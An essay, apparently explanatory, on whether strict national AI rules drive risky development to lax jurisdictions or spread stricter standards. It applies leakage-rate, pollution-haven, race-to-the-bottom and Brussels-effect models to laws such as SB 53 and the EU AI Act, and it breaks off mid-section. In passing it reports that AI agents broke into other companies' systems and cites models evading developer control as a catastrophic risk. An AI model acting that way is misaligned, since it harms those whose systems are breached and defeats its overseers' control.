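# Do strict national AI rules drive risky development abroad or raise standards elsewhere?

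## How a national rule filters AI systems, and how the filter can leak

AI regulation consists of the laws and official standards that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Governments write most of it for a single country or, in the case of the European Union (EU), a bloc of countries. But a developer can train a model in one country, run it on computers in another and sell access to it in a hundred more.

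A national rule filters AI systems in only one of the many countries where they can be developed and sold. It can keep a risky system off that country's market or require the developer to make it safer, but the same system may remain available unchanged elsewhere. A rule can work as intended at home and leave the world no safer if the work it stopped restarts in a country with weaker oversight. It can also affect products abroad, where it has no legal force, if developers change a product for every customer to satisfy one market.

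Some writers on AI policy think strict rules push risky work into havens, jurisdictions whose lighter rules attract activity that other places restrict. Others expect strict standards to spread. Still others expect the market to divide, with products differing from country to country and most developers staying where they are.

### The laws in question

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets conditions on how organisations collect and use data about identifiable people. The European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) regulates AI itself. It sets common rules for selling and using AI systems in the Union, bans certain practices and puts specific requirements on high-risk systems. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations,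 whereas the EU chose binding rules, in force since 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify how it takes effect, and some duties now start later than first planned.

California's SB 53 is a transparency law for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

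The US federal arrangements of 2026 are voluntary, at least on paper. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that this should not be read as a mandatory licence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 29 September, technology executives signed an accord with President Trump that promised independent audits and work to stop AI tools hacking into systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign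 voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

A voluntary arrangement gives a developer little reason to move abroad, because the developer can decline it and stay. If Conner's description is right, though, the federal framework is closer to a binding rule than its text suggests.

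### What a developer can do about a rule

Every binding rule has a compliance cost, which is whatever a firm spends or gives up to comply. The firm weighs that cost against its alternatives.

A firm can follow the strictest national rules everywhere it operates, which lets it maintain one product instead of several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a global firm that meets the strictest of the many regimes it faces, then lobbies other governments to converge on it. The firm's spending on compliance also becomes a barrier to would-be competitors. This is one route of the Brussels effect, the spread of one large market's rules abroad. The spread is de facto when firms apply those rules everywhere, and de jure when other governments copy them.

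A firm can make a local version of its product for one jurisdiction and keep selling the original elsewhere. A chatbot might lack a feature in Europe that it has in America. Or the firm can withhold the product, releasing it in that jurisdiction later than elsewhere or not at all. Withholding makes most sense where the market is small relative to the cost of compliance.

A national rule can move the regulated work abroad. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may continue the same work where there are fewer restrictions. He compares this to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how an activity happens so that lighter rules apply to it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*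 (2025) recounts OpenAI using the same term to warn that AI development will go to jurisdictions with minimal oversight.

Firms can also practice regulatory arbitrage without moving abroad, by changing how they operate. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists several ways in which firms adapt to rules that get stricter as risk rises, including reducing their formal exposure instead of the actual danger and passing the risk on to downstream users. A law that applies from 10^26 operations gives developers a reason to stop just short of that number. SB 53 prevents them from staying under the threshold by shifting computing into later fine-tuning or modification, because it counts that computing along with the original training run. Evasion differs from arbitrage in that the firm keeps doing what the rule forbids and hides it.

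A rule's connecting factor, the fact that brings conduct under a country's law, determines which of these responses lets a firm escape the rule. That factor might be where a developer trains a model, where it sells the model or who owns the company. If a law applies to training, moving the data centre abroad may be enough to escape it. The AI Act applies largely to sale and use in the Union, so a developer that moves its laboratory abroad but keeps selling to Europeans must still meet most of the Act's requirements.

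### Firms that move and governments that give way

Economists have argued about relocation of this kind since the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement put firms in the United States and Canada into competition with firms in Mexico, where pollution rules were laxer. Critics predicted an environmental disaster for Mexico and a jobs disaster for its partners. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, notes that later research sometimes confused two ideas, which people discussing AI can easily confuse too.

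A pollution-haven effect is a change at the margin. When one place tightens its rules, activity elsewhere replaces some of the regulated activity there. In Taylor's account, tighter environmental regulation raises production costs, which reduces exports of dirty goods or increases imports of them. This effect is unsurprising and appears in most conventional economic models.

The pollution-haven hypothesis is a much stronger claim. It holds that differences in rules largely decide where the regulated activity takes place, so when trade opens up, dirty industries leave strict countries for lax ones. Taylor traces it to a model he built with Brian Copeland in 1994, which has two regions, a North with a great deal of human capital and a South with little. The North is richer and so chooses stricter pollution rules. Once trade opens, dirty production shifts south, pollution falls in the North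 and rises in the South, and world pollution goes up because the dirtiest industries are now where standards are lowest. But this result depends on leaving out every other reason to trade. If other differences between countries are added to the model, the hypothesis may fail even though the effect remains.

The effect is necessary for the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A study that finds no effect refutes the hypothesis, and one that finds a small effect counts against it, because the ordinary reasons for choosing a location would outweigh it. If one AI company moves one project after a new law, that is evidence of an effect. It is little evidence that law decides where frontier models are developed, since skilled staff, chips, electricity and investors also influence that decision.

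Taylor adds that the prediction reverses when pollution comes from consuming a good rather than making it, and strict regulation then gives a country an advantage in producing the dirty good. For AI, this plausibly means that a country that restricts the use of a system at home, but not its development, may end up exporting it.

Both ideas describe how firms respond to a given set of rules. In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules, one after another, to attract or keep business. Taylor discusses a similar idea called "environmental dumping", where governments set weaker pollution rules than they would if they were not competing with one another. Firms can move even if no government weakens its rules. Fear of losing firms can also lead a government to weaken its rules when few would ever have left. Relocation alone doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. In the 1994 model,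 dirty industry moves south even though no government sets its rules strategically, and trade still leaves people better off.

### The leakage rate

The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for AI. A rule's leakage rate, L, is the rise it causes in a risky activity abroad, divided by the fall it causes at home. If a law ends ten risky projects at home and causes four to start abroad, L is 0.4. If the law reduces the activity abroad too, L is negative.

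Suppose a rule removes A units of risky activity at home. Each unit carried a risk of h at home, and each unit carries a risk of f abroad. The home country sheds Ah of risk. Abroad, LA units appear, bringing LAf of risk with them. The change in world risk is

−Ah + LAf

and this is below zero only if L is smaller than h/f. The rule makes the world safer, in other words, when the share that leaks is less than the ratio of home risk to foreign risk.

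The following figures are illustrative. They use A = 10, h = 1 and f = 2, so the work is twice as dangerous abroad and the break-even value of L is 0.5.

| L | Change in risk from activity at home | Change in risk from activity abroad | Change in world risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −10 | +12 | +2 |
| 0.4 | −10 | +8 | −2 |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| −0.2 | −10 | −4 | −14 |

The home column is the same in every row, so a government that looks only at its own territory cannot tell a rule that cut world risk by 14 from one that raised it by 2.

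The three views of strict AI rules assume different values of L. Strict rules backfire only if L is positive and greater than h/f. If standards spread, L is negative, because a firm that complies everywhere also reduces the risky activity abroad. If the market divides, L is near zero, because a local version or a withheld product changes what happens at home and leaves sales elsewhere roughly as they were. Evasion affects A instead, because a firm that secretly carries on has removed nothing, even if its projects are officially counted as closed.

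L can rise even if no firm moves. The IPCC describes two channels of carbon leakage. In the first, climate policy raises local fuel prices, and production shifts to regions with weaker rules. In the second, the policy lowers world demand for fossil fuels, which makes them cheaper, so countries without a policy burn more. The second channel might have an AI counterpart if a large country restricted training and the chips and engineers it no longer used became cheaper for developers elsewhere.

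Negative values also have more than one cause. *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) models a small rise in a carbon tax on one part of the economy. Usually the taxed good becomes more expensive, buyers switch to another good, and emissions from producing that other good rise. But the taxed sector may also replace carbon with clean inputs, drawing resources away from the untaxed sector, which then shrinks and emits less without anyone copying a standard.

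L can vary within an industry depending on how widely a rule applies, because wider coverage leaves fewer places for activity to move to. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, finds that studies made before a policy takes effect tend to predict lower leakage when the rules cover more of the world's emissions.

L is harder to measure for AI than for carbon, for two reasons. First, the baseline is hard to establish. IPBES's *leakage effect*, a glossary entry that takes its definition from a 2014 IPCC report, measures the reduction against what would have happened without the policy. AI investment has been growing in many countries at once, so a new laboratory in a permissive country counts as leakage only if it would not have opened there anyway. Second, risky AI activity has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon, and counting large training runs will give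 a different answer from counting product releases. For now, the formula is most useful as a check on arguments, since anyone who claims that a rule will backfire should give some account of both L and h/f.

### Harm that stays and harm that travels

Lead dust from a battery-recycling plant poisons people who live nearby. If a strict law closes the plant and another opens abroad, the first neighbourhood becomes safer and the damage falls on a different one. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, has the same effect on the climate wherever it enters the air, so, as *Carbon leakage and international climate change law* explains, emissions that reappear abroad can undo what a climate policy achieved at home.

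AI causes both local harms and harms that cross borders. A hiring program that wrongly rejects applicants hurts people where employers use it, so a country that bans the program protects its own applicants even if every other country keeps it. The dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk cross borders much more easily. They include expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. According to The Straits Times's account of the September accord, OpenAI and Anthropic have already reported AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. An agent on the internet can reach a server on another continent as easily as one nearby.

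For carbon, h equals f, so any leakage rate below 1 leaves the world better off. For dangerous AI systems, the two may differ. If a haven's developers test less and guard their models less carefully, f exceeds h, and a smaller leak is enough to cancel the gain. If they are less capable and build weaker systems, f may be lower than h, and the rule can tolerate more leakage than a carbon tax could.

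When harm crosses borders, a strict rule can also leave the country that adopts it worse off. In the table row where L is 0.6, if harm stays local, the strict country's residents bear 10 units less harm and people abroad bear 12 units more. A government might defend that outcome to its own voters. But if all harm falls evenly on everyone in the world, and the strict country has a tenth of the world's people, its residents bear 0.2 units more harm than before the rule, in addition to the compliance cost.

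## The view that strict rules push risky AI development abroad

People who hold this view expect a high leakage rate because they think AI developers can move more easily than most businesses and that some governments will be glad to host them. They include companies that object to regulation and writers who want regulation to work but doubt that it can.

### Warnings from companies and from critics of AI

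In December 2024 the British government began consulting on whether AI developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. One option would have required a licence in every case. Another would have created a broad exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. The government favoured a compromise, an exception that rights holders could opt out of. Copyright law applies to training, even though it isn't a safety rule, so developers' replies to the consultation show how they talk about rules on development.

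OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wanted the broad exception. "Laws are set by nations but technologies are borderless," it wrote in *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025). Its full submission, *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), argues that because data centres tie up money and people for many years, companies build them where the law clearly permits the work. Researchers then gather where the training happens. OpenAI gave the example of its Stargate project, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States, which it said was possible because American copyright law allows "fair use". Under the opt-out plan, it expected researchers to leave Britain and its own research team there to have trouble growing. OpenUK (2025), which speaks for open-source technology in Britain, likewise warned that a more restrictive approach could leave the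 country behind the United States and Singapore in AI investment.

OpenAI was lobbying when it made its forecast, which isn't evidence that anyone has moved. In 2023 it chose the UK for its first international office, partly for the research talent, even though the copyright law that developers now describe as an obstacle was already in force. Staff and training can evidently be in different countries, since London-based Stability AI says it does all its training abroad, according to *Permission to Learn*, a report by the think tank Onward. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* records the developers' complaint but calls the law's effect on the economy uncertain.

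Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects an AI equivalent of offshore finance, a danger he considers worse than lost investment. Lawyers and consultants would split an operation among several countries so that no single regulator could stop it. In his example, a firm wants to produce misinformation for an election in a neighbouring country, but its home country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm and buys training data from a country with weak privacy law. It runs the system in a rented Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey.

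Nussbaum also points to shipping. Owners register a large share of the world's ocean-going ships in a few small countries, such as Panama and Liberia, to avoid strict rules on safety, tax and working conditions. He argues that if owners can do this with something as large and easy to track as a ship, software will be even harder to control. These countries profit from the arrangement, so they have no reason to end it.

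But moving a frontier laboratory is harder than changing a ship's flag, which is mostly paperwork, because the laboratory has to move engineers and find a great deal of electricity. Nussbaum accepts that the most effective systems belong to large firms with much to lose from irresponsible behaviour. He expects models to become smaller and cheaper and spread to organisations with less to lose. His comparison fits those organisations better than it fits the leading developers.

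### The trade model behind the warning

The economic theory comes from *North-South Trade and the Environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 1994). In its model, a rich North sets stricter pollution rules than a poor South, and dirty industry moves south. The model includes many goods, from very clean to very dirty, so economists can use it to work out which industries move.

Think of strict regulation as a higher charge for each unit of pollution, and let s be the share of a good's cost that goes on pollution charges. The rest goes on labour. In a simple version of the model, the cost of making the good in the North, relative to the South, is

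(wage ratio)^(1 − s) × (pollution charge ratio)^s

where both ratios are North divided by South, and wages allow for differences in skill. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that northern labour costs 0.8 times as much for the same amount of work and that the northern pollution charge is three times as high. For a fairly clean good, with s = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.91, so the North is cheaper. For a dirtier good, with s = 0.3, it gives about 1.19, and the South is cheaper. The dividing line is at about s = 0.17. Once trade opens, the North makes everything cleaner than that and the South makes everything dirtier.

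Copeland and Taylor explain the resulting rise in world pollution by three effects of trade: changes in how much the world produces (scale), which goods each country makes (composition) and how cleanly it makes them (technique).

For AI, s would be the share of a project's cost that comes from the rule. It is high for a project that needs months of safety testing and low for one that needs a short form. If the model carries over, the riskiest projects move abroad first. A rule could then drive out only a small part of a country's AI industry but much of the danger, and a count of relocated firms would understate the problem.

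But the same economists, Copeland and Taylor, later showed in *Free Trade and Global Warming* (2000) that when the rich North cuts emissions, the South may choose to cut its own out of self-interest, even without a treaty. One reason is that a South that earns more from its exports may want a cleaner environment. So the standard theory allows for leakage but doesn't guarantee it.

### When a developer would leave

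Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, describes the usual assumption that firms relocate whenever moving costs less than they would save on compliance. For AI firms, the savings from moving depend on whether the rule covers development or sales.

Suppose a developer earns a yearly profit of R in the strict country and W everywhere else, before paying for compliance. Compliance costs C a year. Moving the regulated work abroad costs F a year, which includes the one-off expense spread over several years and any lasting disadvantage of the new site, such as dearer electricity. The developer's yearly profit is then:

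| Choice | If the rule covers development | If the rule covers sales |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | R + W − C | R + W − C |
| Move and keep selling there | R + W − F | R + W − C − F |
| Stay and stop selling there | W − C | W |

If the rule covers development, the developer leaves when complying would cost more than moving. The size of the strict country's market makes no difference, because the developer keeps its customers there either way. If the rule covers sales, moving adds a cost without removing the cost of complying. The developer gives up the market only when complying would cost more than it earns there.

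A hypothetical large laboratory would spend $50 million a year to comply with a strict country's rules or $200 million a year to move abroad, and its profit in that country is $2 billion a year. It would stay under a rule on development, because moving would cost $150 million more than it saved. It would also keep selling there under a rule on sales, because compliance would take only 2.5% of that profit. For a hypothetical start-up, compliance would cost $2 million a year and moving $1 million. A rule on development would drive it abroad, because moving would save it $1 million a year. A rule on sales would give it no reason to move, and it would keep selling in the strict country as long as its profit there was above $2 million a year before compliance costs.

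These figures suggest that small firms leave and large ones stay, but strict rules can give large firms a reason to leave too. C includes whatever a firm gives up to comply. If the rule stops the laboratory from training its next model, and that model would have earned 500 a year, then C is at least 500 and the laboratory has good reason to go. An audit requirement and a ban on training are therefore very different tests of this view, even for the same company.

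F can also be much lower for new projects. A company that has not yet chosen a site for its next data centre has nothing to move, so F is only the difference in cost between a site at home and one abroad. OpenAI's argument is most persuasive in this form, where a company keeps its existing offices but makes its next investment elsewhere.

Swire draws a similar distinction between rules on products and processes. California can require every car sold there to meet its emissions standard, wherever the factory is. It has far less power over a Nevada factory's emissions, because it would need Nevada's permission to monitor the factory, and American law limits its ability to penalise goods from other states. OpenAI asked Britain in its submission to regulate what models produce, not their training. That would suit OpenAI commercially, but developers would also find it harder to escape a rule on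 outputs by moving.

Rules on sales work only on developers who want to sell. A group that uses an AI agent to break into computers in a country with strict rules has no customers there to lose, so R is zero and the threat of exclusion from the market does not deter it.

### How a haven could grow without anyone moving

Firms in a lax country may simply grow faster, or attract more of the people who are starting new firms. Let x be the share of the world's developers in the lax country. Then

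dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff in the lax country − payoff in the strict country)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread as people copy those who do well with them. The left side is the rate at which the lax country's share of developers changes. The x(1 − x) factor makes change fastest when the split is even and slow when nearly all developers are in one country, because there are then few examples to copy or few developers left to copy them. If the lax country starts with 5% of developers and has a constant advantage of 0.5 a year, its share reaches half after about six years.

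The advantage is unlikely to be constant, because developers benefit from being near one another. Suppose each country offers a benefit of G multiplied by its share of developers, and the strict country also imposes the compliance cost C. The difference in payoff becomes

C − G(1 − 2x)

and it is zero when x = (G − C)/2G. With G = 10 and C = 4, that is 0.3. A haven with less than 30% of developers loses them, because the pull of the established centre is stronger than the burden of its rules. Above 30% it keeps growing until it has them all. If stricter rules raise C to 6, the tipping point falls to 20%. If C is greater than G, any foothold is enough.

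So if hardly any developers left over a few years, that would be weak evidence against the relocation view while many others were starting up abroad. It would be much stronger evidence if the haven's share were small and shrinking.

Researchers have applied evolutionary game theory to AI regulation, but the models described here don't let developers choose between countries. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with a user, a developer and a regulator. The user decides whether to trust an AI system, the developer whether to follow the safety rules, and the regulator whether to be strict or lenient. In the main settings, a developer gains 4 if users adopt its system, loses 0.5 if it makes the system safe, and loses 1.5 if a strict regulator catches it breaking the rules.

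When users trust every system, a developer that complies earns 3.5 under either a strict or a lenient regulator. One that breaks the rules earns 2.5 under the strict regulator and 4 under the lenient one. A developer that could choose its regulator would therefore choose the lenient one. But the game doesn't offer that choice, and the regulator earns nothing extra by attracting developers from elsewhere.

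Buscemi and colleagues also tried a version in which users know the regulator's reputation and trust a system only if the regulator is strict. A developer under a lenient regulator then sells nothing. It earns zero if it breaks the rules and loses 0.5 if it complies, so it does better in the strict country. Where customers care about safety and can tell which regulator oversees a product, this is a problem for the view that strict rules push development abroad. It matters much less when customers want the dangerous system. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because the researchers had language models play the three roles, and the results differed between the two models they used.

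In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review of gaps in this field, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) write that existing models concentrate too much on winner-takes-all races and neglect users and institutions. They don't mention competition between jurisdictions. To test the relocation view, a model would need to include developers who choose where to work, governments that gain from hosting them, and harm that can cross borders.

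### Two governments competing for one industry

Marwala worries in his United Nations University article that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. Governments may then loosen their rules to compete for developers. Swire recounts the standard version of this argument, which the legal scholar Richard Revesz set out in order to rebut. In it, two identical states start with the ideal pollution standard, seven on a scale of ten. One lowers its standard to attract factories, and the other follows to win them back. Both end up at four, with the same number of factories as before and dirtier air.

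The table below gives illustrative payoffs for two countries and an AI industry worth 10. If the countries have the same rules, each hosts half of the industry. If only one is lax, the whole industry goes there. Under lax rules the industry causes harm equal to 40% of its value, and for now all of that harm stays in the host country. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
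|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A is lax | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

A does better with lax rules whether B is strict (6 rather than 5) or lax (3 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both choose lax rules and get 3 each, although both would have had 5 if they had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The usual remedy is a minimum standard that neither side can undercut. A national government can impose one on its states, but nobody can easily impose one on countries.

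The payoffs in the table are for the case where all of the strict country's developers move. If only a share m of them move, a country that loosens its rules alone gets 3 + 3m. That is more than the 5 it would get by staying strict only if m is above two-thirds.

If half of the harm falls on the other country, the lax country gets 4 + 4m and gains from undercutting once m is above a quarter. Its government captures the same business as before but leaves its neighbour with part of the damage, so even a modest amount of relocation can start a race to the bottom.

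### When competition between governments works

Revesz rejected the prisoner's dilemma by relying on work by the economists Oates and Schwab. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988) models local governments that compete for investment to raise wages. Each government sets a tax on capital and an environmental quality standard. If residents are alike and decide by majority vote, every government sets the tax at zero and chooses the efficient standard, at which the value residents put on slightly cleaner air equals what it costs them.

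A looser standard brings in capital and raises wages, but the residents who earn those wages also breathe the dirtier air. The government therefore loosens its rules only as long as residents value the extra wages more than they mind the extra pollution. On this account, competition may weaken rules, but it doesn't make them too weak.

Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, later described how restrictive such models are. Governments must be too small to affect the national capital market and must not act strategically towards their neighbours. Their taxes must also charge residents and firms for the public services each receives. If a government must fund schools by taxing capital, it collects revenue from every firm it attracts, so it has a reason to set its pollution standard too low. Swire adds that officials must be able to measure the costs and benefits of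 a rule, and must do what their citizens want.

Swire also points out that the governments in Oates and Schwab's model never base a decision on what another government might do. The model leaves out the interaction that creates a prisoner's dilemma, so its result doesn't show that such a dilemma would resolve itself.

The model also assumes that all pollution stays where it is produced. When harm crosses borders, a government still receives the full gain in wages but counts only its own residents' share of the harm. If ten countries suffer equally, each has an incentive to keep loosening its rules until another dollar of wages comes with ten dollars of harm worldwide. Oates himself concludes that a central authority should set the standard for pollutants such as greenhouse gases.

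The other assumptions look doubtful for frontier AI even without this problem. Few countries host the leading developers, so each of their governments is a major player with good reason to watch the others. Officials also have no reliable way to assign a monetary value to the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

One result seems to support competition between governments even when harm is global. In *Think Locally, Act Locally*, Ogawa and Wildasin (2007) find that governments acting alone can reach an efficient outcome without a treaty. In their model, each unit of capital does the same damage, a, wherever it operates, and a share β of that damage also reaches every other country. Driving one unit of capital away therefore reduces the damage at home by only (1 − β)a, because βa comes back from abroad.

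When β is 1, driving capital away achieves nothing, so no government tries to. This is efficient, but only because the world's capital and the damage from each unit of it are fixed, so total harm cannot change. In terms of the leakage rate, L is 1 and the activity is equally dangerous everywhere, so relocation exactly cancels the benefit at home.

In *Transboundary Pollution, Tax Competition, and the Efficiency of Uncoordinated Environmental Regulation*, Yamagishi (2018) changes one assumption by letting governments also decide how much damage each unit of capital may do, a power they use to attract investment. When harm crosses borders, the rules usually end up too loose, though they can be too strict if the voter who decides the policy owns more capital than average. This version is closer to the situation of AI regulators, who can affect how carefully developers work as well as where they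 work. It supports the fear of a race to the bottom, provided that developers respond to differences in rules.

### Whether deregulation defeats itself

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win an AI race, usually between the United States and China. He thinks governments that join such a race misjudge what they will gain. He takes national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it.

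The case for loosening safety rules to stay ahead in AI depends on three assumptions: that a lead would last, that the rules slow developers down, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri disputes all three. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that investment tends to flow towards regulated markets. He also expects weaker safeguards to help hostile states spread disinformation and to put biological weapons within reach of more people. In the longer run, he fears that countries will race to deploy systems nobody can control.

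A government could accept most of this and still deregulate. In the table above, both countries prefer 5 to 3, but a country that stays strict alone gets 0. Abiri concludes that the only way to win is not to play, which is good advice for two governments that can trust each other but much less useful to one that expects its rival to play anyway.

His claim that rules cost little is a better answer to the dilemma, because it changes the payoffs. If C is small, few developers leave, m stays below the level at which undercutting is worthwhile, and a country can be strict alone without losing much. But his example, that environmental standards led to Tesla and BYD instead of killing the car industry, doesn't establish that rules on AI development cost little. Vehicle emissions standards apply to cars wherever they are made, so a carmaker cannot avoid them by moving its factory, whereas a developer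 can avoid a rule on training by training its models elsewhere.

If rivals can catch up within months, a country gains little by deregulating. For the same reason, a strict country that holds back its own developers may delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, unless the countries close behind hold theirs back too.

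## The view that strict rules raise standards elsewhere

The idea that strict rules spread comes from the history of American car emissions. Los Angeles had severe smog in the 1970s, and Congress let California set tighter limits on new cars than the federal government required of other states. As Woods (2022), in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, recounts, California then told carmakers that they had to sell cleaner cars if they wanted to sell there at all. Other states later signed up to California's rules. By the early 2020s, 14 of them were taking part in its clean-car programme, according to Resources' *Can State-Level Regulations Help Reduce National Emissions from Passenger Vehicles?*

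Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, called this the California effect. A firm that sells in a large, strict market must meet the standard there, and it may find it cheaper to build all its products to that standard. Once it has paid to comply, it has a reason to ask its own government for the same rule, because competitors that sell only at home have paid nothing. Environmental groups want the rule too, so they may lobby alongside companies they usually oppose.

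There is some evidence of this outside the United States. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. Cars may be a special case, though. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) looked at the overall cost of pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played a minor role at best.

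### Bradford's five conditions

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) extended Vogel's idea to the world economy. It argued that the EU can set rules for global business without treaties or threats, because foreign companies want to sell to its customers. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) explained that the EU can do this only under five conditions.

The market must be large enough that firms would lose too much money by leaving it, which depends on how much each firm sells there. EU rules on scrapping old cars and on the toxic metals in them changed the practices of Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost none there.

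The government must also have regulatory capacity, which *Even Giants* (2022) defines as the ability to "formulate, monitor, and enforce" market rules. A large market gives a government little power over firms if it can't tell which of them are breaking its rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the example of toys. The EU and the United States have similar safety standards, but the EU has had ten times as many recalls of Chinese-made toys.

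The third condition is a strict standard. A firm that meets the strictest rule usually meets the weaker ones too, so only the strictest can spread this way. Until the 1980s, European firms often adjusted to American consumer and environmental standards. The EU then became stricter, and American firms began adjusting to European standards.

For a strict rule to raise standards elsewhere, it must apply to an inelastic target, meaning something that can't easily move out of reach. Traders could avoid an EU tax on financial trades by trading outside the EU, but consumers wouldn't leave Europe because of stricter food safety rules. This condition explains much of the disagreement with people who expect strict rules to drive AI development abroad, since training can move easily while customers can't.

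These four conditions make a firm comply inside the strict market. For the standard to spread, the product must also be non-divisible, meaning the firm can't make separate versions or would lose money doing so. Sometimes the reason is legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. This stopped the deal even though American authorities had cleared it, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. The reason can also be technical, as when Google had difficulty separating its European data from the rest. Often the reason is cost, and Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its products would meet EU chemical rules, wherever they were sold.

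DVDs are a divisible product because region codes let distributors sell different versions in different places. Labour rules are divisible too, since a company can give its staff in France longer holidays than its staff in Texas.

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, says that non-divisibility is the condition that explains the most in her theory. It is also the easiest to misuse. If an observer calls a product non-divisible because a firm sells one version, and divisible because a firm sells two, the theory fits every outcome and so cannot predict any. To make a prediction, the observer must estimate the costs of selling one version or two before the firm chooses. This can be hard to judge. Cars are the original example of the California effect, yet Bradford lists them as divisible because manufacturers use different technologies to meet different emission standards.

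### One version or two

Suppose a developer pays K a year to make a compliant version of its product and sell it in the strict country. The developer can then sell that version in the rest of the world too, at an extra cost of V, or keep a separate version there, at an extra cost of D. As before, R is its yearly profit in the strict country and W its profit everywhere else, before these costs.

V includes any compliance work that grows with the number of customers, such as human oversight, and sales lost because some foreign customers would have preferred the original. D includes a second round of engineering, testing and paperwork, plus the cost of checking which country each customer is in.

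| Choice | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Sell the compliant version everywhere | R + W − K − V |
| Keep separate versions | R + W − K − D |
| Withhold the product from the strict country | W |

The first two rows differ only in their last term, so a developer that stays in the strict country sells one compliant product everywhere when D is greater than V. This simplifies a comparison by Siegmann and Anderljung. K cancels out, so an expensive rule is no more likely to spread than a cheap one if D and V are the same.

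These figures are illustrative, in millions of dollars a year. A law requires a safety test, which a developer runs once on its base model, the general model behind all its products. The developer then retrains the model to fix the faults it finds. Keeping the unfixed model for other countries would mean maintaining two base models, at an extra cost (D) of 30. Selling only the fixed model loses 12 (V), because it refuses some requests that foreign customers would have paid for. Selling one version therefore saves 18, and people in countries with no such law get the safer model.

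Now suppose the law bans a feature that the developer can switch off by location. Foreign customers still want it, so V is again 12, but D is only 1. Keeping separate versions saves 11, so the law changes nothing abroad.

The same costs affect whether the developer stays in the strict country. It withholds the product there if R is less than K plus the smaller of D and V. If K is 20, it stays only if its profit there exceeds 32 under the testing law, or 21 under the feature ban. A rule that is hard to confine to one country is therefore more likely both to spread and to make a firm give up the market.

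V grows with the rest of the world, because a firm with more foreign customers has more foreign sales to lose, while D stays roughly the same. If foreign sales triple, V under the testing law rises from 12 to 36, and the developer switches to separate versions. A strict market can therefore lose influence just because other markets grow faster. But V can also be negative, if foreign customers prefer the compliant version. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, is a sign of quality in Australia and New Zealand.

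### How a Japanese subsidy changed American cars

Companies' announcements show that some sell one version of a product, but not how much a rule changes products abroad. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026), in *Global Policy Spillovers*, measured this for cars. From 2009 the Japanese government paid buyers about $700 to $1,500 towards a new car if the car beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. Japanese carmakers sold some of the same models in the United States, along with others they did not sell in Japan.

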